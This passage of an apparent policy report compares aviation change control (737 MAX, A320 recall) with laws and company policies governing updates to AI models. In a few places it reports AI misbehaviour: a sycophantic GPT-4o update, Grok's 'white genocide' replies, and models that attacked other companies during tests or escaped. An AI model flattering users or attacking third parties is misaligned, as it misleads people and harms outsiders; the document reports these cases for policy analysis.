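TOPLOC suits open-weight models such as Llama better than closed ones such as Claude, because the checker needs the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement. The provider would publish a commitment, which acts as a sealed fingerprint of its weights, and then prove mathematically that those weights had produced a particular reply, without revealing them. Customers could check whether the commitment changed from month to month. Such proofs are too slow to be practical at present. Ong and colleagues estimate that with one such system, proving a single 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days.

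Secure hardware is more practical. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area of the processor and issue a signed report of the software and weights loaded there. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server's total output fell by less than 3%, although replies took 16% longer to start. Customers would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, and somebody would still have to check that the reported software was sound.

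The cheapest option is for the provider to include a signed version identifier in each reply. This code would identify the exact checkpoint, serving software and system prompt, and carry a digital signature that nobody else could forge. OpenAI's system fingerprint and the model name in Google's responses already give some of this information, but they are unsigned.

| Method | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
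|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The stated weights, prompt and number format produced this reply | How the software picked the tokens; anything about closed weights, unless the checker has them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights matching a published commitment produced this reply | Any step outside the proof, such as routing or a hidden system prompt |
| Secure hardware | A particular chip loaded this software and these weights | Whether the software has bugs; whether the reply came from that chip, unless the report is tied to it |
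| Signed version identifier | The provider claimed that this version produced the reply | Whether the claim is true |

A signed identifier would help with most of the changes that have troubled customers so far, though it looks like the weakest of these. OpenAI and Google have usually known when they switched a name to another model, and customers mainly lacked a clear record of the switch. With signed identifiers in its logs, the shop could find the exact reply at which the version changed and later hold the provider to its statement. The mathematical proofs are more useful against a host that secretly serves a cheaper model.

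A signature can't reveal a fault that the provider hasn't noticed. In August 2025, one would have correctly confirmed that Anthropic's customers were using Claude Sonnet 4, even though some of them were getting Thai words in the middle of English answers.

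## How does aviation control changes to an approved aircraft?

An airliner's manufacturer needs approval before it changes the design, and airlines keep records of the parts and software on each aircraft. If a change turns out to be dangerous, an aviation authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can order airlines to undo it before the next flight.

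These controls sometimes fail. Flight-control software that most pilots had never heard of contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in November 2025 Airbus had to withdraw a software version from thousands of A320-family jets.

### From a design to an aircraft

The US rules begin with the type design. Peri, in *Shop Talk*, a question-and-answer column for pilots, quotes the legal definition, which covers the drawings and specifications that define a product's configuration, its materials and manufacturing processes, and the limits that apply to maintenance. The software in the flight computers is also part of the design.

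Before an airliner carries passengers, the FAA gives three approvals. A type certificate approves the design, once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the safety standards. A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies, once the FAA has accepted its system for making each one match the design. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

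EASA has equivalents of all three, but it relies more on approving companies. A manufacturer with a "design organisation approval" may classify its own design changes and approve the minor ones, under procedures that EASA has accepted and inspects.

### How a design change gets approved

The manufacturer must first classify a change as minor or major. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Classification depends on the change's effect, so a few lines of code that let a computer move the tail further can be major, while a redesigned cupboard may be minor. A minor or major change that might make the aircraft noisier is also an "acoustical change".

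The word "appreciable" is open to dispute. In 2009 the FAA drafted guidance to settle disagreements about the boundary between minor and major changes, and a trade association for parts makers complained that the draft would create more uncertainty, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). A company has a reason to prefer the "minor" classification, because it can then use any approval method the FAA accepts and submit the supporting data afterwards. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and every area it affects meet the standards, explain how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied.

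Standards also get stricter over time. By default, a changed product must meet the standards in force when the company applies for the change. The company may use older standards in three main cases: when the FAA finds that the change is not significant, when the change doesn't affect the area in question, and when meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little safety. Without these exceptions, a manufacturer that wanted to fit better brakes to a 30-year-old design might also have to redesign the cabin doors, so it would probably keep the old brakes.

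A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider all relevant earlier changes, to stop companies from dividing one large change into many small ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* narrowed the rule in 2012 so that applicants need to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects, rather than for the whole product. If a feature is so new that no existing standard covers it properly, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

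An application to change an airliner's type certificate lasts five years, and most others last three. If a manufacturer applies in January 2020 but doesn't win approval until January 2027, it has to move its application date to January 2022 or later and meet any standards that came into force between the old date and the new one. Large changes can take more than five years. Boeing's chief engineer for the 737 MAX started in August 2011, and the FAA approved the first model in March 2017.

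Companies other than the manufacturer can change an aircraft too. A firm that wants to install satellite internet antennas on Boeing jets needs a supplemental type certificate if the change is major. The firm must show that its modification meets the standards, and it takes responsibility for it, while Boeing keeps the original certificate. Anyone else who wants to make the same modification needs the firm's written permission.

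The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), certain Boeing employees make some findings on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, but they work for a company that wants to deliver it on time.

### Changing the software

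Manufacturers usually develop aviation software under DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA both accept as a way of showing compliance. The standard requires more checking for software that could do more harm if it failed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
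| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety, with possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program moves the tail only if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the nose is too high. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with only one condition false. Ten conditions joined in this way need 11 tests rather than 1,024.

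When a company changes approved software, it performs a change-impact analysis. Engineers trace the changed requirement through the design and code to the tests, and look for anything else that uses the same data, memory or processor time. They then repeat the checks on everything the change could affect. This way they don't have to retest the whole program after every change, but a mistake in the analysis can leave an affected part untested.

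DO-178C is mainly a standard for checking that software meets its requirements. If the requirements call for a computer to rely on a single sensor, software that does so can pass every test. Engineers have to find that kind of mistake in a separate safety assessment of the whole system. That assessment also determines the software's level, which sets how much checking is required, so underestimating the harm a failure could cause also reduces the checking.

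Each approved version gets its own part number, and a configuration record lists the exact files and tools that produced it. A mechanic can read the number from the computer on the aircraft and compare it with the approved list. For example, on one type of A320 flight-control computer, part number 3945129118 means the unit contains version L104, and 3945129117 means L103+.

### Reporting defects and ordering repairs

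Manufacturers' duties continue after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer must report certain failures, such as a fire or a malfunction that interferes with normal control, within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. EASA allows 72 hours. Airlines also have reporting duties, so the authorities don't depend only on the manufacturer.

If an authority finds an unsafe condition that probably exists on other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners and airlines to inspect, repair or change their aircraft by a deadline. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. The FAA can also require the manufacturer to propose a design change. Once the FAA approves the change, the manufacturer must make the details available to every operator.

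Authorities normally publish a draft directive and invite comments. For example, EASA posted one draft on 16 April 2026, issued the directive on 8 July and put it into force on 22 July, more than three months after the draft. In an emergency, authorities can skip the consultation and act the same day. But a fast directive can miss the real fault, as the first emergency directive on the 737 MAX did.

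### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the type certificate of the 737, which dates from 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737. Amending the certificate allowed Boeing to use older standards for many parts of the aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines.

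The MAX's larger engines were mounted further forward and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when two kinds of sensor gave high readings. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for a reading from the second kind of sensor. A single faulty sensor could now trigger a movement four times as large. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the movements could add up.

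Change control should have worked at this point, because the enlarged system invalidated part of the earlier safety assessment. But Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the increase. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the increase, but key certification engineers had not.

Jacobsen (2024), an FAA engineer at the time, told a Senate committee that he heard of MCAS only after the first crash. He would have been responsible for technical comments if anyone had raised it as a formal certification issue. When he saw the flight data, he guessed that a software error had moved the stabiliser. A few days later, he was shocked to learn that Boeing had deliberately designed MCAS to use one sensor, and that the aircraft had passed certification that way.

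The House committee found that Boeing failed to tell pilots about MCAS, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Boeing also concealed from the FAA a test in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds.

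On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. The directive did not name MCAS and left the software in place. In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

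Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the MAX death toll to 346. Authorities around the world then grounded the MAX. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA also required simulator training.

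The House committee blamed Boeing for flawed design and a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the FAA. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the ODA did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

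Boeing's concealment mattered, but a good process would have made concealment much harder. If a company has to resubmit a safety assessment whenever a system gains more power over the controls, and the same engineers review both versions, they will find it difficult to miss an increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a command from the pilot, and they face penalties if they hide this information. The FAA approves the people who act for it inside large manufacturers. It may not delegate some findings about critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also strengthened whistleblower protections.

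The inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on when changed aircraft must meet newer standards, to deal better with new technology and exceptions. The FAA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in June 2026, more than five years later. The rule's only amendment in that period, in 2024, concerned fuel efficiency.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on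 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators (BEA), adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

Airbus suspected a recent software version, L104, in the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The same day, it told airlines to restore the previous version, L103+, before flying any affected aircraft again.

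| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The JetBlue aircraft pitches down |
| 28 November | Airbus alerts airlines; EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| 29 November, 23:59 UTC | EASA's directive takes effect |
| 1 December | Airbus reports that fewer than 100 aircraft still need the work |
| 5 January 2026 | The FAA publishes its directive for everyone and invites comments |
| 8 July 2026 | EASA replaces its emergency directive with a more detailed one |

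EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) without the usual consultation because, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators, the control surfaces at the tail, enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The directive allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. It also banned airlines from reinstalling the faulty version, L104, on a repaired aircraft.

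The work was simple on most aircraft. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) told mechanics to read the part numbers of both ELACs, switch off one computer's power at the circuit breaker, load L103+ and read the number again to confirm the change. They then repeated the procedure on the second computer. Airbus estimated that the job would take three hours per aircraft. Some older ELACs could not take new software this way, so airlines had to replace the whole unit.

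About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, potentially needed the change. By 1 December, within three days of the alert, fewer than 100 were left to modify (Airbus, 2025). Airlines had modified the rest or found from their records that they did not need the work. Aircraft with a safe ELAC kept flying throughout.

The fix was cheap as well as quick. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might have needed a modification or replacement. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft at $85 an hour, which comes to $255 each, or $140,250 for all 550. The estimate excludes the cost of replacement computers, for which the FAA had no figures, and of the flights that airlines delayed or cancelled over a Thanksgiving weekend.

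The response was fast, but record-keeping was weaker. Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025) cites industry sources who said that Airbus lacked full, up-to-date knowledge of which aircraft had which software version because airlines reported late. The alert did not list serial numbers, so engineers at each airline spent the first day working out which jets it covered. At least one large airline also ran short of the portable devices that load the software. Colombia's Avianca stopped selling tickets for dates up to 8 December.

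Nobody has yet proved that radiation caused the JetBlue incident. EASA called the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor", and BEA thought the pitch-down probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing the two companies point to that difference and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switches. The explanations may be compatible, since corrupted data could have caused the switch.

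Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) how software can make radiation more dangerous. A high-energy particle can flip one binary digit in a computer's memory, which might turn 00000100 (4) into 01000100 (68). Aircraft computers guard against this by having several channels perform the same calculation and outvote a wrong answer. Software can also keep three copies of important values. If the copies read 4, 68 and 4, the software discards the 68. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but he says this is a guess.

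L104 was meant to be an improvement, and Airbus's list of modifications describes it as "supporting safety beyond standard". A contributor to the engineers' mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* thought people were astonished because the developers, whoever they were, "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Hepher (2025) reported in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* that Thales, which makes the ELAC, said the function in question depended on software it was not responsible for.

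Approval therefore did not keep a faulty update out of the fleet, but part numbers let mechanics identify it, and the older version was still available and approved. Unlike the FAA's first directive on the MAX, this one made airlines remove the suspected software instead of asking pilots to cope with it. Airlines had to act on a link that investigators had not proved, which disrupted travel for thousands of passengers. Those drawbacks were acceptable because the worst case was an aircraft breaking up in flight.

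The return to L103+ was meant to be temporary. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) allows airlines to install any later ELAC that Airbus has approved for the purpose, except the affected units. It also lists the affected ELACs by part number, which the emergency directive did not, and requires airlines to update the flight manuals of the aircraft concerned.

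## What must a company do under law or its own policy when it changes a model?

The law requires much less of a company that changes an AI model than of one that changes an aircraft. European and American rules mostly require the AI company to assess, document or publish something, and usually let it judge whether a change is big enough to trigger these duties.

### One model, however many updates

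The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, and for the systems that companies build with them. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the passage that matters most for updates, which defines a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and including all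 later development by the same provider.

By this rule, all versions of GPT-4o from the same pre-training run were one model, including the flattering version of April 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are also one model under EU law if OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Sol by giving GPT-6 Sol more post-training, but not if it started with a new pre-training run. Customers can't tell from the names which of these OpenAI did.

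Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a company other than the original developer normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A software firm that used another 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to modify it would take on a provider's duties for the modification. If the original developer did the same training, the result would still count as the same model.

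Under the one-life rule, a provider's duties continue when it updates a model, but an update doesn't automatically trigger the steps required at launch. The rule may also give an updated model a later deadline. According to the European Commission, providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. GPT-5 came out five days too late for this extension. GPT-4o qualified, and its updates probably did too, since they did not make it a new model. OpenAI plans to remove the last GPT-4o snapshots from its API in January 2027, so it may never have to make that model comply.

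For models that the rules already cover, the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date. It must also make information available to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers. The shop's developer could therefore ask for a current description of the model behind the returns desk. The duty to inform companies that build on the model is the only one in the Act's model rules aimed directly at API customers. It entitles them to accurate documents, but the provider does not have to warn them before changing the model.

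### When a change requires a new risk assessment

The EU's Code of Practice gives the details for models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can use other means to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, and Meta has refused.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must carry out a risk-management process before they release a new model of this kind or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company to give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and to update the report if a change materially undermines that explanation. The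 Code's examples of changes that might do so include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer. When a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before the change reaches the market.

This is the closest any of these regimes comes to aviation's rule for major changes. But the company doesn't need permission, and it makes the first judgement about what is "material". The AI Office sees the full report, while the public gets at most a summary. A provider that breaks the underlying duties in the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

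Had the Code existed, it might have required a new assessment of the flattering GPT-4o update. The Code covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and flattery is a tendency. But the risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could have argued that flattery without an aim isn't manipulation. A regulator could have answered that the Code also tells companies to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, and that the update reached about 500 million people.

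Both arguments matter only if OpenAI knew that the change was large, and its scored tests had not shown this. A rule that depends on a material change in behaviour works only if the company measures that behaviour. DLA Piper points out in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (DLA Piper, 2025) that the Commission's guidelines leave "significant change" vague, and that fine-tuning with little computing power can materially alter a model's capabilities.

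Signatories must also report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Software that decides about people

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as screening job applicants. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Before selling such a system, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this "conformity assessment" itself.

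The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider described it and its effects in advance, in the documents for the original assessment. National authorities can ask for the documents, and the maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

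The shop's returns desk probably isn't high-risk, but suppose a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants using a model served over an API. The firm assesses its program in January. In March the model's provider points the alias to a new checkpoint, which ranks applicants with career breaks lower. The program may now need a new assessment, although the firm changed nothing and may not know about the update. The Act requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the firm needs to comply. It doesn't explicitly require notice of each update, so the firm has to negotiate for that or pin a snapshot.

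### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed nearly identical rules for the developers of the largest models. *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025) came first. New York then rewrote its own law to copy much of California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026.

All three apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update can bring a model under the law. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then adds two rounds of reinforcement learning at 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> each, the total reaches 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The second round would put the model above the threshold even if it did little more than adjust the model's tone.

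By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. A system card can serve as the report, and the developer may redact trade secrets. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
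|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
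| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes the test it uses to decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. All three states can fine a company for not following its own framework, so a strict test carries more legal risk than a loose one. The company may change the test, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

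New York's new supervisory office could fill this gap, because it may adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. For instance, the office could decide that any new checkpoint scoring much higher on a standard cyber test counts as a substantial modification.

The transparency reports would also be of limited use to customers because they don't have to describe what has changed. The required contents include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. If OpenAI had published a report for the April 2025 update, it could have reused the previous version's report with a new release date.

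The risk summaries wouldn't have helped, since they concern catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A chatbot that harms many people separately by encouraging them to stop taking their medication does not fit this definition.

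For the same reason, none of the failures in GPT-4o, Claude Code or Grok would obviously have been a "critical safety incident". Companies' reports of such incidents are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which begin in California in 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. California and Illinois use similar definitions. These definitions exclude the services where Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes. A host that quantizes an open-weight model has no duty under these laws to report the change.

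Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

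An auditor could therefore ask for a list of the year's updates and check whether the company applied its own test for a substantial update to each. If the company skipped a report that its framework required, the auditor should note the omission. But the auditor checks compliance, and the law doesn't set a minimum sensitivity for the test, so a company that counted only new pre-training runs as substantial might pass.

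Lawyers also disagree about when Illinois will start requiring transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini says only the framework and audit provisions start that year. The statute sets no separate start date for the reports. If the reports are due from 2027, large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, although most will already have written one for California.

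A separate California law, Assembly Bill 2013, has a broader trigger. Developers must post documentation of their training data before they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Assembly Bill 2013 does define that term, and the definition includes any update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. OpenAI's April update would probably have qualified. The documentation might have disclosed that OpenAI had used fresher data and user feedback, but not that the model had become sycophantic.

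### The companies' own triggers

Before these laws existed, the leading developers had written policies about when to test a model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o. The framework required an evaluation of every new frontier model OpenAI planned to release. An incremental update needed one only if it brought an unexpected and significant increase in capability. A major change in how people could use a model, such as releasing its weights, could also require one.

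The framework tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Getting better at flattering people does not make a model more capable in any of these areas, so the April update did not trigger the framework. OpenAI tested the update under its ordinary launch process instead.

Anthropic's policy that spring set measurable limits, calling for a new comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, so these figures are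 examples of possible triggers, not current rules.

Limits like these are easier to apply than words such as "significant", because employees don't have to judge whether a change is important. The time limit also prevents a company from making a large change through many small updates. But the amount of compute used in an update is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality with a few adjustments to its post-training, and xAI changed Grok's with a few lines of text.

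### Consumer law and contracts

A customer who loses money because of an undisclosed model change cannot sue under state AI laws. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and California leaves penalties to its Attorney General. The customer would have to rely on consumer law or the contract.

Consumers in the EU have more specific protection than business customers. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers services that a company supplies over time, whether consumers pay or, in most cases, provide personal data instead. The company may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must also tell consumers clearly about the change and may not charge them extra for it.

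If the change makes the service worse for a consumer in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer may cancel free of charge within 30 days. The consumer loses this right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost.

These rules apply to ordinary changes in personality or quality, which the AI laws mostly don't cover. A secret change that noticeably weakened a paid chatbot would be hard to reconcile with them. But a consumer would still have to show that the change had happened and was more than minor, and most of the evidence is on the provider's servers. The right to cancel a monthly subscription is also of little use to most people.

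The shop is a business, so the directive doesn't protect it. It has to rely on its API contract, and providers often reserve broad rights to change their services. Even the developer who led the protest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect accepted that Google's terms allowed it. A large customer could negotiate for notice of updates or a fixed snapshot, but the shop has little bargaining power.

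### Three changes compared

Suppose a provider keeps a model's name but trains the model to have a warmer personality, rewrites the system prompt in its consumer app, or deploys a checkpoint that is much better at cyberattacks. The table gives the most natural reading of each law or policy, though a regulator or court might read some of them differently.

| Regime | Warmer personality | New system prompt | Greater cyber ability |
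|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to keep documentation current | Update it if it no longer describes the model | Probably nothing | Update it |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation before release, if the change undermines the earlier safety argument | Usually nothing | Evaluation before release, and an updated report to the AI Office |
| EU high-risk rules, for systems built on the model | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | The same | The same |
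| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Nothing, unless the company's own test counts it as substantial | Probably nothing | Public report, if the company's own test counts it as substantial |
| California's training-data law | Public documentation, if performance changes materially | Probably nothing new to document | Public documentation |
| OpenAI's policy of April 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Evaluation, if the increase is significant |
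| EU consumer law | Notice to consumers | Notice, if it changes the service noticeably | Notice, if it changes the service noticeably |

The cyber checkpoint rightly gets the most scrutiny because it could do the most damage. Even there, the company has to decide how large an improvement counts as "much better". A company that wanted to avoid a new report could call a result like the AI Security Institute's for Claude Mythos Preview inconclusive, with some justification, because there were only ten attempts per checkpoint.

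The rules cover system prompts the least, because most of them apply to models and a prompt is part of the system around the model. Yet a prompt change was enough to cause Grok's "white genocide" replies. Under the EU's Code, a material change in how a company uses a model or builds it into a product can require a new assessment. A bad enough prompt could therefore require one, but only if the company recognised in advance how bad it was.

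The rules in the table mostly don't cover accidents. In August 2025, a fault sent Claude requests to the wrong servers, so there was no release for Anthropic to assess beforehand. The incident rules would have applied only if the fault had caused serious harm. None of the AI laws would clearly have required Anthropic to tell anyone about weeks of worse answers.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

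On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

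One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

In October, the Commission confirmed that it had questioned several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. Some lawyers doubted that the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that it doesn't, unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. That answer doesn't apply to an update that a company tests on real users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o before the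 April launch, because those users are already part of the market.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described requests for information as the usual first step and said that investigations could follow, although Punto Informatico had called the Commission's earlier requests an investigation.

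So far the Commission has mostly been gathering facts. The questions Virkkunen described concerned escaped agents, outside testing and monitoring, and none was specifically about companies changing a model under the same name. The monitoring questions may still matter for updates, because a company that can't describe how a model behaves after release can't know whether an update has changed that behavior.

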